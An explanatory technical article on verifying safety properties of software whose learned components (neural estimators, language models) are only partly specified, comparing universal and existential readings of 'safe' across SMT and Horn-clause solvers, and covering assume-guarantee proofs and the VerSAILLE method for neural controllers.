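# Verifying safety properties of software with partially specified learned components: existential versus universal interpretations

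## Programs with a part whose behaviour is only partly known

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a requirement in every case, including untested ones. Such a proof ordinarily starts from the program's full code. Many programs, however, leave some decisions to a part whose behaviour the programmer knows only in outline, such as a neural network that estimates distances from camera images, a language model, or a closed-source library. Anyone verifying such a program has to work from a specification of that part, a list of conditions that its inputs and outputs should meet, which usually leaves many behaviours open. "Safe" can therefore mean two things. Under the universal reading, the program must be safe for every behaviour that the specification allows. Under the existential reading, it must be safe for at least one of them. A program can be safe under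 the existential reading but not under the universal one.

### What a verifier checks

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) explains that a verifier usually takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and reports whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it doesn't, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

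A safety property, in the narrow sense used here, requires that no run of the program reaches a bad state. Leslie Lamport described the idea in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined it formally. Under that definition, if a run violates the property, there is a point after finitely many steps from which no continuation can undo the violation. A finite part of the run is therefore always enough to demonstrate a violation. "Two processes never enter the critical section at the same time" is a safety property. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer may still come however long the wait has lasted.

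### A braking program

Suppose a car has a learned estimator h of the distance to the obstacle ahead, and the program's only rule is to brake when the estimate is at most 30 m. The true distance d is a whole number of metres from 0 to 100, and the estimate h(d) is also a whole number, possibly negative. The safety property is that the car brakes whenever d is at most 20, so the bad state is a car within 20 m of the obstacle with its brakes off. The 10 m between the two thresholds leaves room for error in the estimate.

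The property refers to the distance and the brakes but not to h. Seshia and colleagues recommend stating requirements this way, for the whole system, because the task of a learned part is often hard to state exactly. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from every object.

In this program, the component h is the part whose behaviour is not fully known. Its specification is that h(d) differs from d by at most e, for every d. An interpretation of h is one complete behaviour, in effect a table that gives an output for each of the 101 distances. Two examples are the table with h(d) = d for every d and the table with h(d) = d + e for every d.

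*Decidable Verification of Uninterpreted Programs* (Mathur, Madhusudan and Viswanathan, 2018) studies programs built from uninterpreted functions, a term from logic for function symbols known only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. The paper defines such a program as correct only if it is correct for every possible meaning of the symbols. This is the universal reading with an empty specification. The braking program fails under it because an empty specification allows h(20) = 35.

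The assumption that equal inputs give equal outputs can fail. A camera-based estimator can return different figures for the same distance in sunshine and in fog, and a language model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. The standard remedy is to add whatever causes the difference to the list of inputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) do this for a cruise controller in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, where the estimate depends on the car's state and on environmental factors such as lighting and rain. The braking program leaves out the weather, which is harmless as long as the bound e holds in all weather.

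### How a learned part comes to be only partly known

Sometimes the network does not exist yet. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, designed a controller for doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood rises too far. They began with an arbitrary function f that picks the next dose from the current concentration c. They required that whenever c is within the safe limit, the peak added by the new dose is no larger than the remaining margin below the limit. They then used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that any f with this property keeps the patient within the limit through any number of doses. A separate tool checks a particular network against the condition on f, so the Rocq proof does not change if the network is replaced.

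In other cases the component exists but the caller can reach it only through an interface. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 call sites, places where 40 open-source agent programs call a language model. They found that 48% of the model outputs either decide which operations run next or run as code. At a call site, the program can rely on a contract, a specification that stands in for the component's code. For example, one clause might require the model to pick a tool from those on offer. Weng and colleagues point out that such a clause holds only where the surrounding program checks the reply. By their count, 5.3% of the call sites satisfied the whole contract that their task required. A pipeline of language-model agents produced the required contracts and human reviewers checked its work, so the exact percentage depends on the requirements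 the pipeline assigned to each task.

Network size is another obstacle to verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list benchmark networks that range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. According to Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the available verifiers are practical only for networks far smaller than the large pretrained models that now control robots. They therefore split the robot's policy in two. A large controller reads the images and instructions and passes a short vector to a small safety module, two layers of 32 units each, which chooses the action. The specification of the large controller says only that each number in the vector lies between −1 and 1, and a final squashing step in the controller guarantees this without any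 analysis of the rest. Under the universal reading, the safety module must act safely for every vector in that range, whatever the controller has perceived or hallucinated. The verifier certifies only part of the module's input range, and a check during operation covers the remainder.

Finally, the available knowledge may consist of an error bound or a record of tests. The cruise controller of Miao and colleagues resembles the braking program. It follows the car ahead using a distance estimate from off-the-shelf vision networks that have no error specification. They instead use a "perception contract", which assigns to each true state a set of outputs that the estimator may return. For the braking program, that set would be the whole numbers from d − e to d + e. The contract must satisfy correctness, which means that the system stays safe for every output in the set. This is again the universal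 reading. It must also satisfy conformance, which means that the real estimator's outputs never fall outside the set, but they could check this only against data. Of 45 simulated scenarios in which the uncorrected system became unsafe, a correction based on such a contract kept 33 safe. They suggest that the other twelve may have failed because the contract, which was learned from data, did not cover all of the estimator's behaviour.

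Ordinary software has the same difficulty. In *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts*, Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) prove a program correct by assuming that the library it calls meets certain contracts, but they only test that assumption. In one example, a program fills a set with non-negative integers, then removes them and adds them up. The proof that the sum is non-negative relies on a tested claim about what the removal function returns. The researchers acknowledge that the method can accept an incorrect program as correct.

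A bound like the braking program's can sometimes be proved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark in which one network draws a vehicle at a given distance and another predicts the distance from the picture. For each small range of given distances, the verifier has to show that the prediction stays within a slightly wider range. The proof covers only pictures generated by the first network, so applying it to a real camera requires further argument.

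### Four possible outcomes

What can be proved depends on how much the specification leaves open. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, says a contract must be loose enough for the estimator to meet but tight enough to prove the system correct. In the braking program, e controls that balance, and changing the specification leads to three other kinds of result.

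| Specification of h | A safe interpretation | An unsafe interpretation | Universal reading | Existential reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(d) is within 10 of d | h(d) = d | none | safe | safe |
| h(d) is within 15 of d | h(d) = d | any with h(20) = 35 | not safe | safe |
| h(d) is at least d + 15 | none | h(d) = d + 15 | not safe | not safe |
| h(d) is within 10 of d and at least d + 15 | none | none | safe | not safe |

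If e is at most 10 and d is at most 20, then h(d) ≤ d + e ≤ 30, so the car brakes. The largest e that guarantees this is 10, because e = 11 allows h(20) = 31.

With e = 15, safety can fail at distances from 16 m to 20 m, where an overestimate of 15 m puts the reported distance above 30 m. The specification allows 31 outputs at each of these five distances. The number that trigger the brakes falls from 30 at 16 m to 26 at 20 m, and multiplying the five fractions shows that about 60% of all allowed interpretations are safe. This percentage doesn't affect either verdict, because the universal "no" requires only one unsafe table and the existential "yes" only one safe table. It also isn't the probability that the real estimator is safe, since training does not draw tables at random.

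Under the specification "h(d) is at least d + 15", the car fails to brake at 16 m to 20 m in every interpretation. Better training within that specification cannot help, so the engineer has to change the program or find a different kind of estimator.

The specification in the last row has no interpretation, because no table can both overestimate by at least 15 and err by at most 10. The universal reading therefore holds trivially, since no allowed behaviour exists to serve as a counterexample. The existential reading fails because it needs at least one allowed behaviour as an example. An engineer who writes a contradictory specification by mistake thus gets the verdict "safe" under the universal reading. A separate check that at least one interpretation meets the specification prevents this. If the check succeeds, universal safety implies existential safety.

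### The two readings as formulas

Write Spec(h) for "for every d, h(d) differs from d by at most e", and Safe(h) for "for every d, if d ≤ 20 then h(d) ≤ 30". With ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is", → for "implies", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the readings are:

Universal: ∀h (Spec(h) → Safe(h))

Existential: ∃h (Spec(h) ∧ Safe(h))

The change of connective explains the last row of the table. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, whereas a conjunction is false in that case.

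Denying either formula produces the other one, with "unsafe" in the place of "safe":

¬ Universal: ∃h (Spec(h) ∧ ¬Safe(h))

¬ Existential: ∀h (Spec(h) → ¬Safe(h))

The program fails the universal reading exactly when some allowed interpretation violates the property, and it fails the existential reading exactly when all of them do. For e = 15, the program fails the universal reading because the table that has h(20) = 35 and is correct everywhere else is an allowed interpretation that violates the property.

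### Behaviours of the component and runs of the program

Each formula contains a second quantifier, inside Safe(h), which ranges over distances. Cerrito, Goranko and Paillocher (2023), in *Partial Model Checking and Partial Model Synthesis in LTL*, keep the two apart. They study models of systems in which some facts are blank, either because the designer has not settled them or because the verifier cannot observe them. A completion fills in every blank. One can then ask whether some or every completion has the property on some or every run, which makes four problems:

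| | On every run | On some run |
|---|---|---|
| Every completion | AA | AE |
| Some completion | EA | EE |

A safety property concerns every run, so the universal reading corresponds to AA and the existential reading to EA. Looking for violations leads to the problems in the right-hand column. Refuting the universal reading means solving EE for the violation, by finding one allowed h and one distance at which the car fails to brake. Refuting the existential reading means solving AE, by showing that every allowed h fails at some distance, which may differ for each h.

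In one of their examples, a subway train's doors are open in the first state, and the model leaves blank whether the train is moving. The doors must never be open while the train is moving. Filling the blank with "moving" breaks this requirement immediately, so not every completion is acceptable, but the designer can still fill it with "standing".

The order of the quantifiers matters too. The existential reading requires a single interpretation that works at all distances, which is a stronger condition than having a possibly different one for each distance. Suppose that e = 15 and that the specification also requires h(19) + h(20) to be at least 61. Some allowed table brakes at 19 m and some allowed table brakes at 20 m, but no allowed table does both, because braking at both distances requires two reports of at most 30, which add up to at most 60. The order makes no difference when the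 specification bounds each output separately, as the original one does, because one can then combine the safe entries into a single table.

The word "existential" can also cause confusion because neural network verification tools perform a different kind of existential search. They look for an input that meets a precondition and leads to a bad output, and in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report, a property counts as proved when no such input exists. This search covers the inputs of one finished network with known weights, which is a single interpretation. A proof for that network therefore doesn't show that the property holds for other networks that might meet the same specification.

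Under the universal reading, if the specification is not contradictory, "safe" means that the car will brake in time with any estimator that meets the specification, so the user only has to establish that the installed estimator meets it. Under the existential reading, "safe" means that the car would brake in time with at least one such estimator. The car may still fail to brake in time with the installed estimator, even if that estimator meets the specification.

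## How solvers are asked the question and how two tools can give opposite answers

A verifier translates the program and the property into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, rather than trying every table h one at a time. The solver returns "satisfiable" if some interpretation makes the formula true, "unsatisfiable" if none does, and "unknown" if it stops without deciding. It can assign any meaning to the symbols that the formula leaves open, including h. This freedom leads to the universal reading if the formula describes a violation and to the existential reading if it describes a proof of safety, so two correct tools can give opposite verdicts on the same program.

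### From a program to a formula

The translation relies on two statements that verifiers add to programs, which Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains with a small example. The statement assume(φ) silently stops the run if the condition φ is false, and assert(φ) raises an error if φ is false. A program is correct if no assert can fail. With these statements, the braking program looks like this:

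```
assume(0 <= d && d <= 100);
x = h(d);
brake = (x <= 30);
assert(d > 20 || brake);
```

The verifier turns each assignment into an equation. If a program assigns to the same variable several times, each assignment gets its own copy of the variable, because a symbol in a formula has only one value. The braking program assigns to each variable once and needs no copies. Its verification condition is that the assumptions and equations imply the assertion:

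(0 ≤ d ≤ 100 ∧ x = h(d) ∧ (brake ↔ x ≤ 30)) → (d > 20 ∨ brake)

The program is correct exactly when this formula is true for all values of its symbols. An SMT solver, however, looks for values that make a formula true. The verifier therefore negates the condition and asks whether the negation can be true, which Bjørner, McMillan and Rybalchenko, in *Program Verification as Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe as the usual practice. Here the negation simplifies to:

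0 ≤ d ≤ 20 ∧ h(d) > 30

Any solution violates the property, and if no solution exists, the original condition always holds. Searching for a violation avoids quantifiers in the formula, which helps keep the problem decidable, and any solution gives the engineer a specific failing case.

The solver treats h as an uninterpreted function. In the definition Rümmer uses, a formula is satisfiable if it is true under some meaning of the symbols that the background theory does not define. The background theory here is integer arithmetic, which defines ≤ but not h. The solver therefore picks a table of values for h as well as a distance d, and might return d = 20 with h(20) = 31. If it answers "unsatisfiable", it has ruled out every combination of a table and a distance, so the program is safe under every interpretation of h. A solver that can also run the component on chosen inputs can only pick tables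 that match the outputs it observes, which is the idea behind satisfiability with oracles.

The verifier adds a specification to the query as another condition. The specification applies to every distance, but here the verifier only has to state it for the distance that the program passes to h. With e = 15, the added condition is d − 15 ≤ h(d) ≤ d + 15, and the solver can still find a violation, such as d = 16 with h(16) = 31. With e = 10, the largest bound that guarantees braking, the query is unsatisfiable. One instance of the specification is enough because any allowed output at one distance can be extended to a complete allowed table by setting h to the true distance everywhere else. A specification that links outputs at different distances can require more instances, including some for distances that the program never passes to h.

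### Horn clauses, where "satisfiable" means safe

The braking program makes one decision and stops, but a real controller repeats the decision in a loop. A verifier can copy out the loop body a fixed number of times, but then it doesn't check longer runs. To cover runs of any length, it usually needs an invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts, remains true after each pass, and implies the property.

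Finding an invariant can be difficult even for a short program. Rümmer's example is a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, with the current number in a and the next in b, and the property to verify is that the result is never negative. The obvious candidate, a ≥ 0, is true throughout every run but fails as an invariant, because the state a = 0, b = −1 satisfies it and one pass of the loop from that state makes a equal to −1. The stronger condition that both a and b are at least 0 works.

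Constrained Horn clauses leave this search to the solver. Each clause is a rule in which a constraint and some unknown predicates imply either another unknown predicate or "false". For the braking program, three clauses are enough:

```
(1)  0 <= d <= 100                    ->  Start(d)
(2)  Start(d) and x = h(d)            ->  Est(d, x)
(3)  Est(d, x) and d <= 20 and x > 30 ->  false
```

Each clause must hold for all values of d and x. The predicate Start covers the states before the call to h, and Est covers the states after it. Clauses (1) and (2) force the predicates to include every state the program can reach, while clause (3) forbids the bad ones. If some choice of predicates satisfies every clause, no run reaches a bad state. Weiser, Esen and Rümmer (2026) state in *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* that a program is safe when its clauses are satisfiable. "Unsatisfiable"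 means that the clauses lead to a contradiction, and the steps leading to it describe a failing run.

A verifier that uses both kinds of solver has to translate the answers. In *CHC solvers in Stainless*, Gambhir and Kunčak (2024) added Horn solvers to Stainless, a Scala verifier that previously relied on SMT solvers. One test program is a recursive function that returns 0 for inputs up to 0 and otherwise adds 2 to its result for the next smaller input. The property to verify is that the result is never −1. Stainless had kept unfolding the function until it ran out of stack memory, whereas the Horn solver Eldarica returned "satisfiable" with the invariant that the result is at least 0. The new interface reports this to Stainless as "unsatisfiable", because in Stainless "satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists.

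Even within a single tool, "satisfiable" can have opposite meanings. Bjørner and colleagues describe a notation for the solver Z3 in which the user writes rules followed by a query for a bad state, and "satisfiable" means that the program can reach that state. When Gambhir and Kunčak gave Z3 their clauses in the standard format for Horn problems, "satisfiable" meant that the program was safe.

Swapping the two words is enough as long as invariants are the only unknowns. An invariant is part of the proof, so the verifier may use any invariant that works. But the verifier cannot choose the component h, which is part of the program and whose behaviour depends on training. In the clauses, however, h, Start and Est are all symbols without a fixed meaning, so a solver that may choose all three can pick a component that makes the proof succeed, along with an invariant.

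### Strict and loose semantics

How one defines satisfiability for Horn clauses determines whether the solver may choose h. The definitions use structures, each of which gives a meaning to every symbol of the background theory. Integer addition and comparison have one intended structure. Adding h to the theory gives a separate structure for each possible table of h's values.

Rümmer, Hojjat and Kuncak (2013), in *Disjunctive Interpolants for Horn-Clause Verification (Extended Technical Report)*, count a set of clauses as solvable if, for every structure, some choice of the unknown predicates makes all the clauses true. Rümmer's later chapter calls this the loose semantics. Under the strict semantics, one such structure is enough. According to the chapter, existing Horn solvers more commonly follow the strict version, as SMT solvers do. Write P for the unknown predicates and Clauses(h, P)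 for the statement that all the clauses hold:

Loose: ∀h (Spec(h) → ∃P Clauses(h, P))

Strict: ∃h (Spec(h) ∧ ∃P Clauses(h, P))

For a given table h, suitable predicates exist exactly when the program is safe with that table. The loose semantics therefore gives the universal reading, and the strict semantics gives the existential one.

If the braking program has no specification for h, a solver using the strict semantics can choose h(d) = 0 for every d, let Start contain all distances from 0 to 100, and let Est contain only pairs with x = 0. Clause (3) then never applies, since no estimate exceeds 30. The clauses are satisfiable and the verdict is "safe", but this verdict relies on a hypothetical estimator that makes the car brake at every distance. The SMT query for the same program was also satisfiable, with h(20) = 31, but its verdict was "not safe". Neither solver has made a mistake. Under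 the loose semantics, the Horn verdict would agree with the SMT verdict, because the table with h(20) = 31 forces the pair (20, 31) into Est, and clause (3) forbids that pair.

The strict semantics can produce a "safe" verdict for a program that is unsafe under both readings. Suppose the specification is that h(d) is at least d + 15, which no safe estimator meets. An engineer might write it as an assumption after the call, which adds the condition x ≥ d + 15 to the left-hand side of clause (2). The solver can again choose h(d) = 0. This choice breaks the specification, so the assumption stops every run, Est can be empty, and the clauses are satisfiable. The engineer has to state the specification as a separate clause about h to restrict the solver's choice, for example that h(d) < d + 15 implies "false". The clauses are then unsatisfiable, which is the correct result.

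Bjørner and colleagues argued in 2012 for the universal version, in which a solution must exist for every interpretation of the background functions. They noted that SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, cannot express this directly, because "for every function" would have to come before "there is an invariant". Reversing the order requires each predicate to take the functions as extra arguments, because the right invariant may depend on what the component does.

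The certificate that comes with a "satisfiable" answer can show which reading a tool used. *Bit-Precise CHC Satisfiability Using Theory-Modular Reasoning* (Rappoport, Grumberg and Vizel, 2026) defines satisfiability in the strict way, as the existence of one suitable model. Its definition of a solution is more demanding, since the formulas for the predicates must make the clauses true in all models of the theory. If h is part of the theory, such a solution would prove safety for every table. When e = 10 and clause (2) assumes the specification, the formula x ≤ d + 10 for Est is such a solution, because it rules out the bad state whatever h is. A certificate that also has to define h, for instance as the constant 0, establishes only the existential reading.

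### What current tools do with an unknown function

Many Horn-clause tools avoid the ambiguity by not accepting unknown functions. In the benchmark format of the solver competition CHC-COMP (2023), every symbol the user declares must return true or false, and the constraints may contain only variables and functions with a fixed meaning, so an estimator that returns a number can't be declared. Bjorner's change to the Z3 source code, *check for uninterpreted functions in tail for PDR*, similarly made a Horn engine check its rules for uninterpreted functions, and clause (2) would fail that check.

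Without functions like h, the theory normally has a single structure, so "some structure" and "every structure" are equivalent. Rümmer remarks that people often formulate Horn clauses so that both semantics give the same result. This explains how Weiser and colleagues can adopt the strict semantics and still equate "satisfiable" with "safe". "Satisfiable" and "safe" are no longer equivalent if someone adds a free function to the theory, or gives the clauses to a general SMT solver, which accepts such functions and looks for any interpretation of them that satisfies the clauses.

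The survey *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2021) uses a third convention, which gives the constraints one fixed interpretation and interprets uninterpreted functions as building trees. Applying f to a produces a tree with f at the root and a below it. A function therefore still gives equal outputs for equal inputs, but it must also give different outputs for different inputs. A program that asserts h(19) ≠ h(20) would count as safe under this convention, although a real estimator can easily return the same value for both distances.

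An engineer who doesn't know which reading a tool applies can test it with a program that calls h(0), where h has no specification, and asserts that the result is 0. A tool that applies the universal reading must report a violation, and one that applies the existential reading must report "safe".

### Replacing the function by an arbitrary value

The usual way to get the universal reading from a Horn solver is to remove h from the clauses. Bjørner and colleagues describe how Boogie, a widely used tool for generating verification conditions, does this for procedure calls. Boogie first asserts that the call meets the procedure's precondition. It then gives the variables arbitrary values, a step known as "havoc", and assumes that these values meet the procedure's specification. For the braking program with e = 10, the call x = h(d) becomes:

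```
havoc x;
assume(d - 10 <= x && x <= d + 10);
```

Clause (2) then becomes "Start(d) and d − 10 ≤ x ≤ d + 10 imply Est(d, x)". Since a clause must hold for all values of its variables, Est must include every output the specification allows. The solver can no longer set the component's behaviour, and it reports "safe" for e = 10 and a violation for e = 15.

Another version replaces the function with a relation H(d, x), meaning that x is a possible output for d. Gambhir and Kunčak encode Scala functions this way, with clauses derived from the function's code. A component without analysable code has no such clauses. If H appears only on the left-hand side of clauses, the solver can make it empty. The call then never returns, so no later state is reachable and the program counts as safe even if an allowed output would lead to a violation. To prevent this, the verifier has to add a clause that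 puts every allowed output into H, such as "d − 10 ≤ x ≤ d + 10 implies H(d, x)".

Both versions lose the information that equal inputs give equal outputs. Suppose one part of the car's software calls h(d) to decide whether to brake, and another calls h(d) again to decide whether to cut the engine power. Each acts if its estimate is at most 30, and the property is that the two decisions agree. If h is a function, both calls return the same estimate, so the decisions agree for every possible table, even without a specification. But if each call returns its own arbitrary value, the first estimate can be 30 and the second 31, and the verifier reports a violation that the real component would never cause.

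| Encoding, with no specification for h | Braking program | Two decisions must agree |
|---|---|---|
| SMT search for a violation, h a function | violation | safe |
| Horn clauses, h a function, strict | safe | safe |
| Horn clauses, h a function, loose | violation | safe |
| Horn clauses, arbitrary value per call | violation | violation (false alarm) |

A tighter specification makes the false alarm less likely to matter but rarely removes it. With an error bound of e, two allowed estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold at each of the 2e distances from 31 − e to 30 + e, so only e = 0 rules this out. For e = 10, these are the distances from 21 m to 40 m.

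If the program makes a known number of calls, the verifier can restore the lost information by adding, for each pair of calls, the condition that equal inputs imply equal outputs. This takes n(n − 1)/2 conditions for n calls, but a loop may make any number of calls. The verifier can also store the whole table in an array that every predicate carries as an argument, with h(d) as the entry at position d. The array is a variable of the clauses, so the clauses must hold for every table. Z3's Horn engine handles arrays, according to Microsoft's *Generalized PDR with SPACER*. However, the solver then has to find invariants about arrays, which is harder than finding invariants about a few integers. Bjørner and colleagues considered a similar use of arrays for functions in SMT-LIB but set it aside because the reformulated problem does not mean quite the same thing as the original.

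### Choosing the model for a network or a language model

A neural network with fixed weights and no random steps returns the same result whenever its complete input, here the camera frame, is the same. Modelling repeated calls on one frame as separate arbitrary values can therefore only cause false alarms. If two calls use different frames, however, the results can differ even when the distance d is the same. A model of h that depends only on d should then let each call return its own arbitrary value within the error bound.

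A language model that samples its replies is not a function of the prompt. Suppose an agent program queries such a model twice with the same prompt about whether a command is harmless, first to decide whether to warn the user and then to decide whether to run the command. The property to verify is that the program never runs a command it has warned about. If the verifier treats the model as a function, the two replies always agree and the proof succeeds. In operation, the first reply can be "harmful" and the second "harmless", which is a real violation that the proof missed. The verifier should instead allow an arbitrary reply at each call, restricted only by the checks in the surrounding program.

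Listing the random seed as another input does not make the proof valid, because two calls with different seeds can still return different replies. Treating the learned component as a function becomes correct again if the program stores the first reply and reuses it, which also fixes the bug in the agent program.

Modelling a deterministic component as returning an arbitrary value on each call can raise false alarms, but it never hides a violation, because the arbitrary values include everything the component could return. Modelling a component as a function when its output for the same input varies between calls is worse, because it can lead to a false proof. Arbitrary values are therefore safer when it is unclear whether the component is deterministic, for instance because the hardware may round differently from one run to the next.

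### Division by zero

Partly specified functions also turn up in programs without any learned component. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants*, part of a guide to Z3, explains that functions in classical first-order logic, including division, have a value for every input. SMT-LIB therefore has to give x/0 some meaning. For integers and real numbers, it requires the usual result when the divisor is not zero and leaves the result open otherwise. Division is still a function, so 10/0 always equals 10/0, but a solver may assign it any value.

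Suppose the car estimates the time until it reaches the obstacle as d/v, where v is the closing speed, and brakes if the result is at most 2 seconds. The property is that the car does not brake when v = 0. An SMT solver searching for a violation can set d/0 to 0, which makes the car brake, and report "not safe". A Horn solver that follows the strict semantics can set d/0 to 100 for every d and report "safe". The tools disagree as before, although nobody has declared an unknown function.

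A ban on uninterpreted functions therefore has to cover division as well. Z3's source code does this by recording a division or remainder as an uninterpreted function unless the divisor is a nonzero constant. The CHC-COMP format's grammar does not exclude the problem, since division is one of the functions with a standard meaning. Rappoport and colleagues avoid it by fixing a single model of integer arithmetic for their whole analysis. In SMT-LIB's theory of bit-vectors, which represents fixed-length machine numbers, unsigned division by zero also has a fixed result, the number whose bits are all 1.

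These conventions may not match what the running program does. In many languages, dividing an integer by zero stops the program with an error, and the C standard places no requirement on what happens. The reliable solution is to assert v ≠ 0 before the division. The verifier then reports the missing check, and the value the solver assigns to d/0 no longer affects the verdict.

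## The case for requiring safety under every interpretation

Suppose an engineer knows only that the estimator in the braking program has an error of at most e. Any table within that bound might be the one in the car. If one allowed table leaves the brakes off at 20 m, a verifier that answers "safe" is wrong about every car with that table. Safety under every interpretation is therefore the weakest condition that justifies the answer "safe" when the engineer knows only the specification.

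Supporters of the universal reading also point to practical advantages. The proof stays valid when a new component replaces the old one, as long as the new one meets the same specification. The proof can be written without access to the component's weights or code, and one tool can analyze the program while another examines the component.

### The assume-guarantee rule

All of these advantages come from one rule of inference. Let N be the component actually installed, and let Spec and Safe have the same meaning as before:

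Program proof: ∀f (Spec(f) → Safe(f))

Component check: Spec(N)

Conclusion: Safe(N)

The program proof must show that the program is safe under every interpretation of its learned components that their specification allows. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* to systems in which a neural network controls a physical device.

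For the braking program with e = 10, the program proof is a short calculation showing that any estimate within 10 m of the true distance triggers the brakes whenever d is at most 20. The component check must show that the installed estimator N is within 10 m of the true distance at each of the 101 distances. If N passes, the program proof applies to it, because the proof covers every estimator within that bound.

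If the supplier ships a retrained estimator, the engineer repeats only the component check. Raising the braking threshold from 30 m to 35 m requires rechecking only the program proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this division for systems whose learned parts change often, because engineers need not reverify the whole system after an update that meets the same contracts.

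The rule fails if the program is proved safe only under the existential reading. With e = 15, both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the installed N might be one of the allowed estimators that return 35 at 20 m.

Many specifications hold only under certain conditions, so researchers often write a contract as a pair (A, G). *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines A as an assumption about the component's inputs and G as a guarantee about its outputs, and calls a component valid if A implies G. For the estimator, A could be that the true distance is between 0 and 100 m, and G that the error is at most 10 m. When A is false, the contract does not restrict the component's output. *ScenicProver* (2025), which works with the probability that a random run satisfies a contract, therefore counts a run on which A fails as a success. The program proof has to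 show that A holds whenever the program calls the component.

In a control loop this can look circular, because the estimator is reliable only while the car stays within range, and the car stays within range only because the estimator has been reliable. Induction over the steps resolves this circularity. A must hold at the start, and each step in which the component satisfies its guarantee G must lead to a state where A holds again. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) builds this into its definition of a contract, under which a component may assume A at every step and must guarantee G at every step.

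### Proving a whole family of controllers safe

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that applies the rule to networks that control moving vehicles. Its program proof uses differential dynamic logic (dL), which handles programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The dL formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of the program α. The program can contain the statements v := * and ?φ, which Boogie writes as "havoc v" and "assume(φ)".

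Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) explain the method with a very small example in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. A car is at position p on a line and has to keep p above 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. Instead of one controller, the proof covers a control envelope, a program that may take any action from a permitted set:

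```
v := *; ?(p + T*v > 0)
```

The envelope allows every velocity that leaves the car at a positive position after T seconds. If T is 0.1 and p is 2, any velocity above −20 is allowed. Between two decisions the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv, and both ends are positive, so p > 0 is an invariant of the loop. The proof assistant KeYmaera X can verify this for any number of rounds. The result covers every controller that always picks an allowed velocity, but it does not show that any particular controller does so.

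The ModelPlex technique then turns the envelope into an arithmetic formula, the controller monitor, which relates the state before a decision to the state after it. Here the essential part is p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the new velocity. The formula can serve as a runtime monitor, but VerSAILLE uses it to verify the network in advance. A network verifier searches for a position p > 0 at which the network's output v⁺ gives p + Tv⁺ ≤ 0. If no such position exists, the network never leaves the envelope.

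Teuber and colleagues prove in general that if a sound network verifier finds no input that satisfies the invariant and violates the monitor, the safety proof for the envelope also holds for the network, however long the system runs. The check can skip states outside the invariant, such as those after a collision, because a safe system never reaches them.

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed format, but realistic envelopes contain polynomials, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic, which divides the inputs into regions, replaces the polynomials with linear approximations and passes the resulting queries to an existing verifier. It then checks each reported counterexample exactly and discards any caused by the approximation. In their aircraft study, plain rewriting could have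 produced up to 39 trillion queries for a single network, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

### Cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance

In the cruise control study, a car follows another car that drives at constant speed, and the distance between them must stay above 0. The invariant is that p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp, where p is the distance, v the relative speed and B the maximum deceleration. Full braking from a closing speed v takes a distance of v²/(2B), so the invariant means that full braking can still prevent a collision. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows gentler actions only when full braking at the next decision would still prevent a collision.

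Teuber and colleagues trained two networks, with two and four layers of 64 units, and checked them for all distances from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. Each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds. The larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these choices led to simulated crashes. One unsafe choice came at a distance of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. Braking at B = 100 would have stopped the approach within a distance of 3.125 and prevented the crash.

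They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the verifier certified it everywhere except at distances below 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency-braking controller can take over. The dL proof did not change, so each new version of the network needed only a new component check.

VerSAILLE was compared with four tools that analyse the network and the moving car together. Only one of them proved anything, which was that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds from a set of states 0.009% as large as the one VerSAILLE covered. That took 711 seconds, while the VerSAILLE check took 124. These tools follow the system forward in time and accumulate approximation errors, whereas the invariant means that VerSAILLE only has to check the network's single decisions.

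The aircraft study used networks from earlier research that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 units and picks one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". An earlier dL proof for the collision avoidance system ACAS X supplied the envelope. Teuber and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft was in level flight, left out the advisory "clear of conflict", and checked the networks separately for each previous advisory:

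| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
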